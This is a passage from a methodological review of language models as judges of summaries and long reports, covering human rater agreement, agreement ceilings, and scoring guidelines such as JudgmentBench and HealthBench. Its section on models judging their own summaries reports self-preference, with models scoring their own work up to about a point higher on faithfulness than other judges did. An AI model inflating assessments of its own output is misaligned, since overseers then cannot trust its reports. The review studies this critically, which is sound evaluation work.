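| Sources | 48 English texts in 12 genres | Chinese web novels, research papers, groups of news articles, recorded talks, EU laws |
| Human summaries | five per text, written to shared guidelines | one per text, taken from existing datasets |
| Models | Claude 3.5, GPT-4o, two small open models | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B, Kimi-K2.5 |
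| Raters | three Master's students in computational linguistics | three crowd workers per item, from 167 who had passed a test |
| Items rated by people | 48 | 1,820 |

Better models can't explain the difference, because the study with the newer and stronger models is the one that favoured people.

Looking at each criterion separately resolves part of the contradiction. *References Matter* scores four models and human summaries on four criteria, which gives 16 comparisons between a model and the human average. The models scored higher in nine, tied in one and scored lower in six. Six of the nine higher scores were for coherence or fluency. The largest gap favoured the human summaries, which scored 4.48 for consistency against 4.14 for Llama 3. "Typically outscored" therefore overstates the models' lead, which was narrow and came mostly from coherence and fluency.

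Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues found the same pattern on form. Summaries by GPT and Claude scored higher than human ones on coherence, by 0.13 to 0.25 points on a five-point scale. But human summaries scored higher than every model's on informativeness and faithfulness, by 0.17 to 0.51 points. Raters who had to rank six summaries overall evidently gave content more weight than polish. A study that collects only overall preferences can favour either human or model summaries, depending on what its raters care about.

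The length of the sources probably matters too. A 50-token summary of a short text leaves little room to show better judgment about what to include, and selection becomes harder with longer sources. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues divided the research papers into three groups by length and compared the scores that model judges gave. Human writers led the models in informativeness by 0.18 points on the shortest papers and 0.54 on the longest. In coherence, the models were slightly ahead on the shortest papers, but the human writers were ahead on the longest.

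The raters differed as well. To join the larger study, crowd workers had to score 20 sample items much as an expert in the field had, and only 167 of 787 candidates passed. The researchers later dropped anyone whose scores differed too much from the other raters'. This screening excludes careful people who disagree with the expert as well as careless ones. The high agreement among the remaining raters (alpha of 0.70 or more on every criterion) partly results from this screening.

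The researchers paid 81 people to write 120 new summaries without AI tools, because the original human summaries may have been in the models' training data, which could have biased the comparison in either direction. With the new summaries, the human lead on informativeness and faithfulness grew slightly in all five datasets. This is good evidence for most of the material but weaker evidence for the novels, because the writers had two hours for each source. According to their instructions, a novel may exceed 100,000 characters, which would probably take longer than two hours just to read.

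Even faithfulness scores depend on what the claims are checked against. When the researchers checked claims against both the source and the web, human summaries scored higher than the models' summaries. When they checked against the source alone, the human-written news stories about research papers scored 0.689 and the models averaged 0.741. The journalists had added background that was true but absent from the papers. On the other four datasets, human summaries scored higher under both methods. Anyone running a self-evaluation study has to decide in advance whether accurate outside knowledge counts as an error, and tell both the human participants and the model.

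### When the models judged their own summaries

The same five models also served as judges. Each scored all six summaries of every source, including its own, without being told who wrote them. The main analysis excluded each model's scores for its own summaries, and the judges preferred the human summary in 70% to 95% of comparisons. When an appendix includes those scores, the human summaries still lead every model on informativeness and faithfulness, but by 0.21 to 0.37 points instead of 0.24 to 0.53. The table shows how many points each model gained on the human summaries when its own scores were included.

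| Model | Informativeness | Faithfulness | Coherence | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

All 20 changes favour the model. They are small because each comes from adding one judge to four. Claude's own verdict on faithfulness moved the average by 0.23 points, so it must have differed from the average of the other four by about 1.15 points. By this calculation, the models rated their own summaries more favourably than the other judges did by 0.15 to 1.15 points, on a scale that spans only four points.

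Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that self-preference shows mainly on coherence and conciseness, because the human summaries lost their lead only on those criteria (on coherence for GPT and Gemini, and on conciseness for GPT). But the human summaries had led by less than 0.1 points in those three cases, so a small shift was enough. The largest shifts were on faithfulness, where the implied self-preference averages about 0.7 points, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 for the other three criteria. Self-preference is worse on faithfulness because readers most need an honest verdict there, and because the source text should have made those errors easiest to find.

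The researchers had each model summarise their paper and marked the mistakes. They counted as an error Gemini's claim that self-judgments mainly inflate scores for informativeness and faithfulness. Gemini was wrong about informativeness, whose scores changed least, but the paper's own figures support its claim about faithfulness.

These numbers compare a model with other models, so they can't show whether the model overrates itself or the others underrate it. The paper doesn't report how far each model's verdicts on its own summaries were from human ratings of the same summaries, but this could be worked out because people rated 1,820 of the items.

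A smaller experiment tested whether models could use self-criticism to improve their summaries. Each model reread the source and its own draft, looked for inaccuracies and omissions, and rewrote the summary. On 120 items, human summaries beat the first drafts on faithfulness in 68% of comparisons and the revised ones in 64%. On informativeness, they beat the first drafts in 71% and the revised ones in 69%. The revisions did worse than the first drafts on conciseness. If the models had recognised most of their own errors and omissions, the gap should have narrowed more.

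### Judges that rarely choose the human summary

A third study seems to point the other way again. Fang, Liu and colleagues (*Blind to the Human Touch*, 2026) gave nine judges pairs of summaries, one by a person and one by a model, of 562 articles from CNN/DailyMail and WikiSum. To keep length from influencing the choice, they used only articles whose human summary had 95 to 105 words and asked the models to write about 100. Each judge saw each pair in both orders, and a choice counted only if it was the same both times.

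The judges rarely chose the human summary. When its wording overlapped heavily with the model's, most judges picked whichever summary came first (or last) in both orders, so their two choices conflicted. As the overlap fell, they chose the model's summary more often. Only the smallest judge, with a billion parameters, did not follow this pattern.

Some of this is unsurprising, because many of the high-overlap summaries were rewordings of the human summary, which left little to choose between. Nobody rated the pairs, so the study can't show how often the judges were wrong. About half the articles came from CNN/DailyMail, whose human summaries SummEval's experts had given low ratings.

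The results also can't be extended to judges in general. The judges tested here had between one and about twelve billion parameters, and the much larger judges in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* preferred the human summary most of the time. Judge size, the quality of the human summaries and the use of pairs instead of a ranking of six could each explain the difference.

Fang and colleagues found that a 12-billion-parameter Gemma and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral had much the same preference for summaries by a tiny third model. Anyone testing for self-preference by comparing a model's own summaries only with human ones would mistake this shared preference for favouritism.

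### What people and models find hard

Agreement on average can hide disagreement about particular cases. Cong and colleagues looked for this in SummEval with a Rasch model, a statistical tool from educational testing. Examiners use it to separate how good an essay is from how strict its marker happened to be. The version for ratings on a scale works with the odds that a rater gives one score and not the score just below it:

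log-odds of the higher score = quality of the summary − strictness of the rater − strictness of the criterion − difficulty of that step on the scale

Fitting the equation to all the ratings gives an estimate of each summary's quality, adjusted for harsh and lenient raters, and a predicted score for every rating. Suppose the predicted score is 4.2 but the rater gives a 2. The rater's strictness and the summary's overall quality don't explain that 2.2-point difference. Cong and colleagues averaged these differences over all raters for each summary and criterion, and took a high average as a sign that the summary was hard to judge on that criterion.

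They fitted the model once to the eight human raters and once to 17 open models with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters.

| Comparison | Correlation of quality | Correlation of difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| All people, all 17 judges | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| All people, seven larger judges | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| Experts only, seven larger judges | 0.69 | 0.09 |

Using larger judges barely improved the agreement between model and human ratings of quality. Excluding the crowd workers' ratings improved it a great deal, which means much of the models' apparent error was noise in the human ratings. But the correlation between how hard people and models found each summary to rate stayed near zero throughout.

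A case counted as hard if its difficulty was above the median for its group. By that measure, consistency was hard for the models in 75% of cases and for people in 51%, while coherence was hard for the models in 35% and for people in 57%. Checking facts against an article is laborious but has a definite answer, and people mostly reach it. Judging coherence is partly a matter of taste. The models may look steadier on coherence because they favour similar writing, which would not make their judgements correct.

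A simple classifier could partly predict which cases would be easy for people and hard for models. For judgements of consistency, it relied on features such as how many numbers and negations the summary contained. Its accuracy was modest (0.63, where guessing gives 0.5), but high enough to suggest sending number-heavy text to a person first.

Cong and colleagues are careful to define "hard" narrowly, as scatter in the scores that the equation fails to predict. The equation gives each summary only one quality value, so a well-organised summary with a false claim will look hard even if every rater scores its organisation and accuracy correctly. The judges were also small models. Frontier models may be more consistent, although the self-judgments on faithfulness in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* are not encouraging.

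### People mark different errors

People should be able to agree on whether a source supports a claim, which would give summaries an advantage as a test. The hotel study tested this by having two crowd workers read each of 496 advertisements and mark the exact words that were misleading, incorrect or impossible to check against the hotel's description.

The two sets of workers rarely marked the same passages. On a scale where 1 means identical markings, their agreement was 0.34 for longer descriptions and 0.28 for shorter ones, even when any overlap counted and the type of error didn't matter. Only 24% of the workers passed attention checks, one of which was an advertisement for a Dubai hotel that promised views across the Hudson River. The company's specialists reviewed 60 of the marked passages and found no real error in 32. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers who couldn't quickly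 find a fact in the description marked it as an error.

The models didn't agree on a standard either. GPT-4o marked far too much, often with nonsensical reasons, and o3-mini marked very little, though the few errors it marked were real. For the shorter descriptions, GPT-4o overlapped with the workers about as well as they did with each other (0.27 and 0.29, against 0.28), although Schmidtová and colleagues write that no model matched the agreement between people. GPT-4o's overlap was this high partly because it marked about twice as many passages as the workers did. Since the workers agreed so little with each other, a model can match their level of agreement and still be a poor judge.

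Crowd workers are the weak point here, and careful experts would presumably do better. But a long report makes the problem worse, because a fact that is hard to find in a hotel description is much harder to find in 40 cited papers.

### What a summarisation result licenses

Summarisation is still a useful test of faithfulness to a source, which is what it tests best. If a summary lists 400 patients in a trial and the article lists 40, a checker can identify the error without judging style. Writing reports that cite their sources requires the same skill. Developers can also learn a good deal from summaries about whether a model notices its own unsupported claims, provided that qualified people check the summaries.

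Harder sources can also add some of the difficulty that short news articles lack. To assess a summary of a novel, the judge has to know what happened in chapter 40, and to assess a summary of several conflicting news reports, it has to notice what each report left out. But the summary of a long source can still be short. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues limited the models' summaries to 1,024 tokens even for novels. Scientific surveys like those in SurGE test both how well a model uses many sources and how well it organises a long document, but they take far more work to rate.

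A high score on SummEval is evidence only that the judge can separate badly flawed news summaries from sound ones when given the article. It doesn't justify using the same model to choose among its own drafts, which are likely to be close in quality and free of the obvious faults of the older systems in SummEval.

A judge's failures on summarisation predict how it will do on long-form writing better than its successes do. A judge that misses a contradiction between a 100-word summary and a 500-word article will probably miss the same kind of contradiction in a report with dozens of sources. The exception is a failure that the test itself caused, such as the negative fluency scores on text without capital letters.

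To measure how well a model judges its own summaries, a study needs expert ratings of those summaries. If the model scores them half a point too high for faithfulness, that result applies only to faithfulness in summaries of that length. Only a test on the model's 10,000-token reports can show whether it also overrates their structure or coverage.

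## Collecting the human reference judgments

Any fault in the human reference judgments distorts the model's result. If the raters skim the reports, even a model with excellent judgment will seem to disagree with them at random. If they overrate confident prose, a model that does the same will look accurate.

### Who should judge

Specialists can catch a false claim that reads well, but they are scarce, and the text's eventual readers may value different things. The choice of raters can also reverse a result. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked trained writers and three chatbots to write passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 well-known authors. Two groups of readers compared pairs of passages, one human and one AI, and chose the better-written one without knowing which was which. The published odds ratios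 imply that 28 readers with Master of Fine Arts training in writing chose the AI passage about 27% of the time, while 516 college-educated general readers chose it about 57% of the time. A model judge that slightly preferred AI text would look biased compared with the first group and about right compared with the second.

(The paper describes the MFA readers' preference for human text as six- to eight-fold, but its odds ratios in effect count each choice twice, as a win for one passage and a loss for the other. Human passages won between two and a half and three times as often.)

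The MFA readers agreed with each other moderately well on quality, with a kappa of 0.41 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The general readers' agreement was barely above chance, at 0.08. The MFA readers could still be wrong, and loyalty to human writers may have swayed them, since they had written the human passages, although nobody judged their own. Loyalty can't fully explain their choices, because they chose the AI passage 58% of the time after the researchers had trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works.

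High agreement among raters can also be misleading. SummEval's crowd workers at first agreed with each other more than its experts did, but Haldar and colleagues found that the crowd scored coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance almost as if they were one quality. The average alpha between scores on two different criteria was 0.45 for the crowd and 0.05 for the experts. When scores on all of a study's criteria vary together like this, the raters may be recording one overall impression several times.

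Hwang and colleagues advise matching the raters to the purpose. A study of whether a model notices substantive errors in its own reports needs true specialists, ideally reading answers to questions they wrote themselves. People who know the general field are better for predicting what an ordinary user would think. Trained freelancers with relevant work experience are a cheaper option for checking claims against a source.

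### How many raters and how many texts

Mei and colleagues read 284 recent papers in which people evaluated long-form text. Among the papers that gave numbers, the most common number of raters was three and the median number of rated items was 170. None of the 284 calculated in advance how many items it needed. If a judge agrees with people on 65% of 170 pairs, the margin of error is about 7 points either way, which is too wide to distinguish it from a judge whose true rate is 60%.

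Adding texts usually helps more than adding raters per text. Suppose a budget covers 300 readings of text pairs, each rater picks the better text 80% of the time, and the judge does so 75% of the time. With one rater on each of 300 pairs, the judge would match the raters on 65% of pairs, which is 5.4 standard errors above chance. With three raters on each of 100 pairs, the judge would match the majority on about 70% of pairs, but this is only 4.3 standard errors above chance because there are fewer pairs.

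Two raters per text is a sensible minimum. With only one, researchers can't measure how often people disagree, and the scores for individual texts may be too unreliable to match equally good ones, which a test for favouritism requires. Each rater should also read texts by every writer. Otherwise, a strict rater who happens to get most of the model's own reports will make the model appear to overrate itself.

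### Whole texts or parts

The main experiment on this choice used summarisation models that are now obsolete. *LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of rating how faithful 120 summaries of science-fiction stories and biomedical papers were to their sources. The summaries averaged a little over 200 words. In one method, raters gave the whole summary a single score. In the other, they marked each clause as supported by the source or not, and the score was the share of supported clauses.

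Judging by clause cut the standard deviation between raters, on a 100-point scale, from 18.5 to 6.8 for the stories and from 11.8 to 7.3 for the biomedical summaries. Both methods ranked the summarisation systems in the same order.

Better judgment doesn't explain all of this improvement. Averaging about twenty yes-or-no answers evens out individual mistakes, even if the raters are no more careful. The whole-summary scores for the stories also came from different raters in an earlier study, and the raters who judged by clause had help from highlighted passages in the source. The highlights probably mattered little, since they barely changed accuracy in a separate test.

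Rating only half the clauses gave nearly the same ranking of summaries as rating all of them. Kendall's tau between the two rankings, a correlation based on how many pairs fall in the same order, was between 0.78 and 0.89. Some of that correlation is automatic, because the full score includes the same half. Rating only half the clauses also increased the spread between raters by 30% to 40%.

Sampling is nearly essential for long reports. Raters in the study took a median of 41 seconds per clause. At that rate, if a clause has about ten words, one rater would need more than eight hours to judge a 7,500-word report. A random tenth of the report would take under an hour and contain about 75 clauses, several times as many as a whole summary in the study.

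Raters who judge a report clause by clause miss omissions and problems that span several clauses. Each clause can look correct on its own even if the report contradicts itself between chapters, draws a conclusion that its evidence doesn't support, or never answers the question. Weighting all clauses equally also makes a wrong publication date count as much as a wrong drug dose. Krishna and colleagues tested only faithfulness and warn that their findings may not apply to coherence or the choice of content. Raters should therefore check facts and citations in parts, and score structure, argument and coverage separately after reading the whole text.

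People and the model judge also need to check the same parts of a text. When Hwang and colleagues let experts choose which claims to check, the judge agreed with their citation ratings in 50% to 63% of pairs. In a follow-up where both checked the same claims, agreement was 69% on whether claims were fully supported and 75% on whether the citations were relevant.

### Hiding who wrote the text

Readers may rate a text lower if they know a machine wrote it, so *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) did not tell its 28 expert and 131 lay judges which passages were AI-written. The experts had written some of the human passages, so none of them judged their own.

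Removing names doesn't stop readers from guessing who wrote a text. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, a detection program identified 97% of the AI passages produced before the extra training, and the more confident the program was, the less the MFA readers liked the passage. The readers may have recognised AI writing and penalised it, or they may have disliked clichés, which also make AI writing easier to detect. To investigate, researchers can ask raters, after they score each text, whether they think a human or an AI wrote it. If those who guess "AI" give the same text lower scores than those who guess "human", the blinding has probably failed.

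Reformatting a text to hide its source can also change its quality. Hwang and colleagues put all reports into one format so that experts couldn't tell which system wrote them. The experts then consistently ranked reports by Elicit, a research assistant, lower than the model judge did, and the researchers suspect their reformatting partly caused this. Leaving Elicit out raised the correlation between the human and model rankings of systems from 0.40 to 0.70.

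Raters shouldn't see the model's verdict either. When Hwang and colleagues showed experts the judge's reasons for disagreeing with them about which passages were relevant, the experts stood by their own answer only 15% to 17% of the time. Otherwise they switched or accepted the judge's answer as a reasonable alternative. They may have been correcting real oversights, but people who start from a model's opinion can't check it independently. The *Overview of the NTCIR-19 Automatic Evaluation of LLMs 2 (AEOLLM-2) Task* (2026) describes a competition to evaluate long research reports. The competition used a language model to give preliminary scores for qualities such as insight and comprehensiveness, which raises the same concern.

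### Settling disagreements

Only about 30% of the papers that Mei and colleagues read explain what they did when raters disagreed. Among those, 38% took a majority vote, 24% averaged the scores and 17% had raters reach a consensus.

A majority vote suits a choice between two texts, but it gives the same result for a 2–1 split as for a unanimous verdict. Averaging scores keeps more information, but it can also hide disagreement as wide as that among the experts who rated the *NORA* manuscript's rigour. Discussion is best at catching plain oversights, such as a contradiction only one rater noticed, but it can give the most persuasive rater too much influence.

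When raters revise their scores after seeing each other's, as SummEval's experts did, the scores are no longer independent. A ceiling based on the revised scores would be too high, so a study should also keep the original ones. Dropping the disputed texts is worse, because it removes the hard cases and makes the judge look better than it is.

### The human agreement ceiling

Suppose one of two reports is better, and each rater independently picks it 80% of the time. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. A perfect judge always picks the better report, so it matches a single rater 80% of the time. It matches the majority of three raters whenever at least two are right, which happens 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of the time.

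| Reference judgment | Perfect judge | Judge as good as one rater |
|---|---|---|
| One rater | 80.0% | 68.0% |
| Majority of three | 89.6% | 73.8% |
| Majority of five | 94.2% | 76.5% |

So a judge's agreement could exceed 68% here, although studies often treat the agreement between two people as the upper limit. Comparing a judge's agreement with a majority to the agreement between two individuals overstates how good the judge is. A judge only as good as one rater would match the majority of three raters 73.8% of the time and seem better than people, who match each other 68% of the time.

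In real data too, measured agreement can be higher against a majority verdict than against individual people. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people and a judge scored 168 images. The average kappa between the people was 0.53. The judge's kappa was between 0.53 and 0.58 with each person, and 0.73 with their majority verdict. For text labelling, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that comparing models with the majority of three people instead of with individuals raised the models' alpha by 0.08 on average, though the models' answers were the same.

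A fairer method is to leave out one rater at a time. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares both the judge and the omitted rater with the remaining raters to determine which represents them better. Haldar and colleagues made a similar comparison on SummEval, scoring each expert against the median of the other two. The table shows the average alpha.

| Criterion | One expert against the other two | Gemma 3 | Qwen 3.5 |
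|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Consistency | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Fluency | 0.57 | −0.38 | −0.19 |
| Relevance | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

Both models appear to beat the experts on relevance, but the comparison slightly favours the models. They are compared with the median of all three experts, which is less noisy than the median of two used for the experts. The difference between criteria is more informative, because an alpha of 0.5 is close to the expert level for relevance but well below it for consistency.

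When a rater is scored against the majority of the other raters, the rater's own vote must be left out of that majority. *TASTE* (2026), a collection of graphic designs that five raters compared in pairs, reports a ceiling of 74.1% and describes it as one rater's accuracy against the majority of the other four. But its formula divides the number of votes on the winning side by five, so each rater's own vote counts towards the majority. Five raters choosing at random would average 68.8% by that formula.

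The 80% example also depends on all pairs being equally hard. If raters are instead always right on half of the pairs and right 60% of the time on the other half, their average accuracy is still 80%. But two raters now agree on 76% of pairs, and a majority of three is right on only 82.4%. Extra raters help less than the simple formula predicts because the errors are concentrated in the hard pairs. Shared errors are even harder to detect. If every rater overlooks an invented citation, they will agree perfectly, and a judge that catches it will count as wrong.

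### When there is no right answer

Raters can also disagree without anyone being wrong. One specialist may want the main finding first and little else, while another wants every relevant study discussed. In Hwang and colleagues' study, one expert's overall preferences mostly followed their ratings of relevance and coverage, while another expert gave much more weight to whether citations supported the claims. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) found two groups of story readers. The mostly lay group valued readability and varied vocabulary, and the mostly expert group cared more about how the themes developed.

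If 60% of readers prefer report A and 40% prefer report B, adding raters will only confirm the split. A judge that picks A agrees with 60% of readers, the most possible with a single choice, but scores 100% against the majority label. A study can test whether a split comes from taste or carelessness by having the same people judge some of the texts again a few weeks later. People who were guessing will change their choices more often than people with settled tastes.

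Forcing raters to choose can create disagreement as well. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, recommend letting raters mark every answer they consider reasonable. If three of ten raters prefer report A, one prefers report B and six would accept either, the result of a forced choice depends on the six. A wins 9–1 if they all pick A and loses 7–3 if they all pick B, even though the raters' opinions are the same in both cases. In an experiment on toxic online comments, the judge chosen by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allowed for raters accepting more than one answer. Those comments were short, but two drafts by the same model are often close enough in quality to cause the same problem.

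When raters' tastes differ, a study should publish the share of raters who chose each text and compare it with the judge's stated probability or with its choices over repeated runs. If readers fall into distinct groups, the study should report a result for each group. It also helps to group the texts by how much the raters agreed. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), all five raters agreed on only about a quarter of the items, and the judge's performance depended strongly on how much the raters agreed.

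A self-evaluation study should report agreement among its human judges separately for the model's own texts and for other writers' texts. The judges may disagree more about one set, perhaps because its texts are closer in quality. The model's agreement with the judges would then be lower on that set even if it judged both sets equally well.

### What studies report

Published papers often leave out the details needed to check any of this. Mei and colleagues started with 9,172 papers from major computational-linguistics conferences between 2023 and 2025. They used keyword searches and three language models to narrow these to 1,891 that appeared to include human evaluation of long-form text. They sampled 356 of these, found that 284 qualified, and recorded which of 20 details about the human evaluation each of those 284 reported.

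| Detail | Share of papers reporting it |
|---|---|
| Number of items rated | 85% |
| Number of raters | 77% |
| Guidelines for raters | 52% |
| Agreement between raters | 46% |
| Payment | 29% |
| Standard errors, deviations or confidence intervals | about 10% |
| Calculation of the sample size needed | 0% |

The median paper reported 7 of the 20 details, even though Mei and colleagues gave credit for any mention. Not every detail applies to every study, but they would expect a paper to report about 15. Their own paper has a similar lapse, giving their agreement on yes-or-no questions as 81% in the methods section but 73% in the sample paragraph they offer to other researchers.

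Their counts also show that human evaluation is becoming less common in this field. It appeared in 61% of long-form papers in 2023, 66% in 2024 and 43% in 2025. The number of papers with human evaluation still rose, from 446 to 872, but the number of long-form papers nearly tripled. These shares are approximate because language models sorted the papers, and about a fifth of those sampled for reading did not qualify.

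Krishna and colleagues surveyed 162 papers from 2018 to 2022 on long summaries and found that 73% had no human evaluation of those summaries. Of the 44 papers with human evaluation, 12 reported agreement between raters and only two released the raw ratings. Other researchers need each rater's original scores, not just an average for each text, to recalculate the ceiling, try a different rule for ties or look for groups of raters with different tastes.

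## Writing the scoring guidelines

Scoring guidelines specify what raters, whether people or models, should look for in a text and how they should judge what they find. The guidelines take several forms, and raters using one form can miss a fault that would be obvious with another.

Suppose a town asks a model for a 2,000-word report on whether to replace its diesel buses with electric ones. The report is well organised, cites its sources, and covers price, range, charging, maintenance and pollution. It concludes that electric buses will pay for themselves. But by its own figures, an electric bus costs $300,000 more than a diesel one and saves $20,000 a year. Recovering the extra cost would take 15 years, and the town replaces its buses after 12. The table shows how this report might score under five kinds of guideline.

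| Form of guideline | Possible verdict on the bus report | What the verdict hides |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 7 out of 10 | which faults the rater noticed, and how much each one cost |
| A score for each quality | organisation 5, coverage 5, accuracy 4, argument 1 | the failed argument, once somebody averages the scores (3.75 out of 5) |
| Weighted yes-or-no criteria | 18 of 20 points | anything that is not on the list |
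| Comparison with a reference text | 60% of the reference's points, by weight | good points that the reference lacks |
| Bare preference | better than a shorter report with the right conclusion | how good either report is, and why one won |

With a single overall score, two raters may both give a report a 7 even though one missed the payback error and the other noticed it and forgave it. If the model also gives its report a 7, its agreement with the raters doesn't show that it judged the report well.

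Separate scores help only if raters keep the qualities apart, which SummEval's crowd workers largely failed to do.

Lists of criteria tend to focus on coverage, because a criterion such as "discusses charging" is easier to write and check than "reasons well". In the example, the report can meet nine of the ten criteria by discussing the right topics, and only one requires its conclusion to follow from the figures. Without that one, the report would get full marks. Longer texts also have more chances to meet each criterion, so HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 clinicians' queries described in *InclusionMed* (2026), has a score adjusted for length.

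Comparing reports with a reference text can penalise a good report for taking a different approach. Asking only which report is better doesn't measure how good any of them is, because if a model writes four bad reports, one of them will still be preferred.

### JudgmentBench

The most direct comparison of criteria lists with preferences is *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which used 30 tasks of the kind large law firms handle, such as drafting a checklist for a share sale or finding weaknesses in an opponent's motion. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 50 versions of each document at each of three quality levels. It was prompted for "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" work on six qualities, including depth of analysis, completeness and willingness to take a position.

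The raters were 51 practising attorneys with a median of ten years' experience. For each task, an attorney received three documents, one at each level. The attorney either scored all three against a list of criteria written by legal experts or chose the better document in each pair. This produced 1,539 scores and 1,530 preferences.

| | Criteria list | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Single judgments that favoured the higher level | 54.2% | 66.9% |
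| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling the attorneys | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| Median time per judgment | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The advantage looks much larger in the second row because each pair of levels had about 17 preferences per task, and pooling them cancels out many individual errors. A model that chooses between two drafts makes only one judgment, so 66.9% is the more relevant figure.

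The three constructed levels only weakly support the claim that preferences measure quality better. The researchers labelled each document by the level requested in the prompt, and had no independent proof that an "excellent" document was better than a "good" one. An attorney with over 30 years' experience found the differences realistic, and GPT-5.4 preferred the higher level in 69 of 100 pairs in one comparison of neighbouring levels and 67 of 100 in the other. But attorneys with at least 20 years' experience followed the intended order in only 55.7% of their preferences, compared with 74.3% for those with four to seven years. The senior group had only seven attorneys, so this difference could be due to chance. It could also mean that the prompt produced qualities that impress junior lawyers more than senior ones.

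Length is the bigger problem. The higher-level document was longer in 99.3% of pairs, so always choosing the longer one would have given an almost perfect result. "Excellent" documents were typically twice as long as "intermediate" ones. To test the effect of length, the researchers had Claude write new lower-level documents that were longer than the "excellent" ones, and 12 of the attorneys judged 300 of their earlier pairs again using these documents. The "excellent" document's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

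If being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it, length accounts for about 66% of the original advantage over chance, and the "excellent" document would win 57.0% of the time at equal length. That is close to the 54.2% for criteria lists, but the samples differ and nobody scored the reversed pairs with a list. The result also doesn't prove that the attorneys were biased, because a longer legal memo may cover more exceptions, and the new documents may have gained substance as well as length.

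The lists may also have measured something that the prompt barely changed. When the researchers compared documents from different levels on one criterion at a time, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. In a sample of five lists, 67 of the 84 criteria matched one of the six qualities in the prompt, mostly completeness. This is a good reason to doubt these particular lists, but a list with more criteria about reasoning might have done better.

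Eight language models also ranked documents in the intended order more often when stating preferences than when scoring with lists. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, did so in 89.0% of its preferences and 46.5% of its list-based comparisons. It may have recognised better legal work, or it may have favoured longer documents. GPT-5.4's lists failed partly because, on average, it gave the higher levels more points but also deducted more from them, so the net scores were nearly flat, at 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3 from the lowest level to the highest. Without the deductions, it placed "excellent" above "intermediate" in 83% of tasks, compared with 37% with them. None of these results measure self-evaluation, and because Claude Opus 4.6 wrote every document, judges could not favour one writer over another.

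A self-evaluation study can use both methods. Preferences between texts of similar length can test whether the model ranks texts correctly. Scores can test whether its ratings are too high or too low, and show which faults it misses. Comparing every pair is faster than scoring only when there are few texts. At the attorneys' speed, scoring ten reports takes about 47 minutes, and comparing all 45 pairs takes about 86. Comparing only some of the pairs would take less time.

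### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench is the best-known large list of criteria. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote its 48,562 criteria for 5,000 health conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. The criteria apply to a chatbot's next reply, which is much shorter than a report. Most are specific to one conversation, so they can name the exact advice a good reply should contain.

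Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, as Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) explain in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*. A negative criterion describes a fault, and a reply that has the fault loses the points. The score is

score = (points for all criteria met, including negative ones) ÷ (sum of all positive points)

with results below 0 raised to 0. In one of their examples, a patient with haemophilia is bleeding and has falling blood pressure. The list awards 10 points for telling the user to call for emergency help in the first two sentences, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for giving a specific dose of clotting factor. It deducts 10 for failing to direct the user to emergency help. The reply, from the assistant that the researchers' own company makes, mentioned fluids but met no other positive criterion. Its total was 7 − 10 = −3 out of a possible 25, so it scored 0.

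The missing advice lowered this reply's score by 20 points, because the reply lost the reward and also incurred the penalty. A large penalty can make sense because it stops a reply from making up for a dangerous omission by covering many minor topics. But raising negative totals to 0 hides the difference between a poor text and a terrible one. Researchers who need to rank a model's worst reports should keep the raw totals.

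Critics also question the weights. *GAPS* (2025) objects that physicians assigned the points without a transparent reason for ranking one element above another. Unlike HealthBench, ClinConsensus, a Chinese medical benchmark with 30 criteria per case, gives no credit to a reply that covers too few of them.

OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with physicians' to check whether a model could apply the criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that the comparison data contain 60,896 physician judgments on 29,511 cases, each consisting of one reply and one criterion. Physicians judged the criterion met 77% of the time, so a judge that always answered "met" would be 77% accurate. OpenAI used macro F1 instead of accuracy, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies "met" and "not met". Always answering "met" gives a macro F1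 of only about 0.44.

GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 for agreement with physicians, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) found 0.707 when it repeated the test on a sample. In *MeditronFO* (2026), physicians scored 0.672 when compared with one another, so GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians at least as well as they agree among themselves.

That is a good result, but it covers only 34 general criteria that recur across conversations. The criteria written for single conversations had no such check, and a judge can do well on the general criteria but apply the specific ones differently. In *MeditronFO*, Gemma-4-31B scored 0.698 on the physician comparison, almost the same as GPT-4.1, but was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on the conversation-specific criteria. A study that writes its own criteria should therefore compare the judge with people on a sample of each kind.

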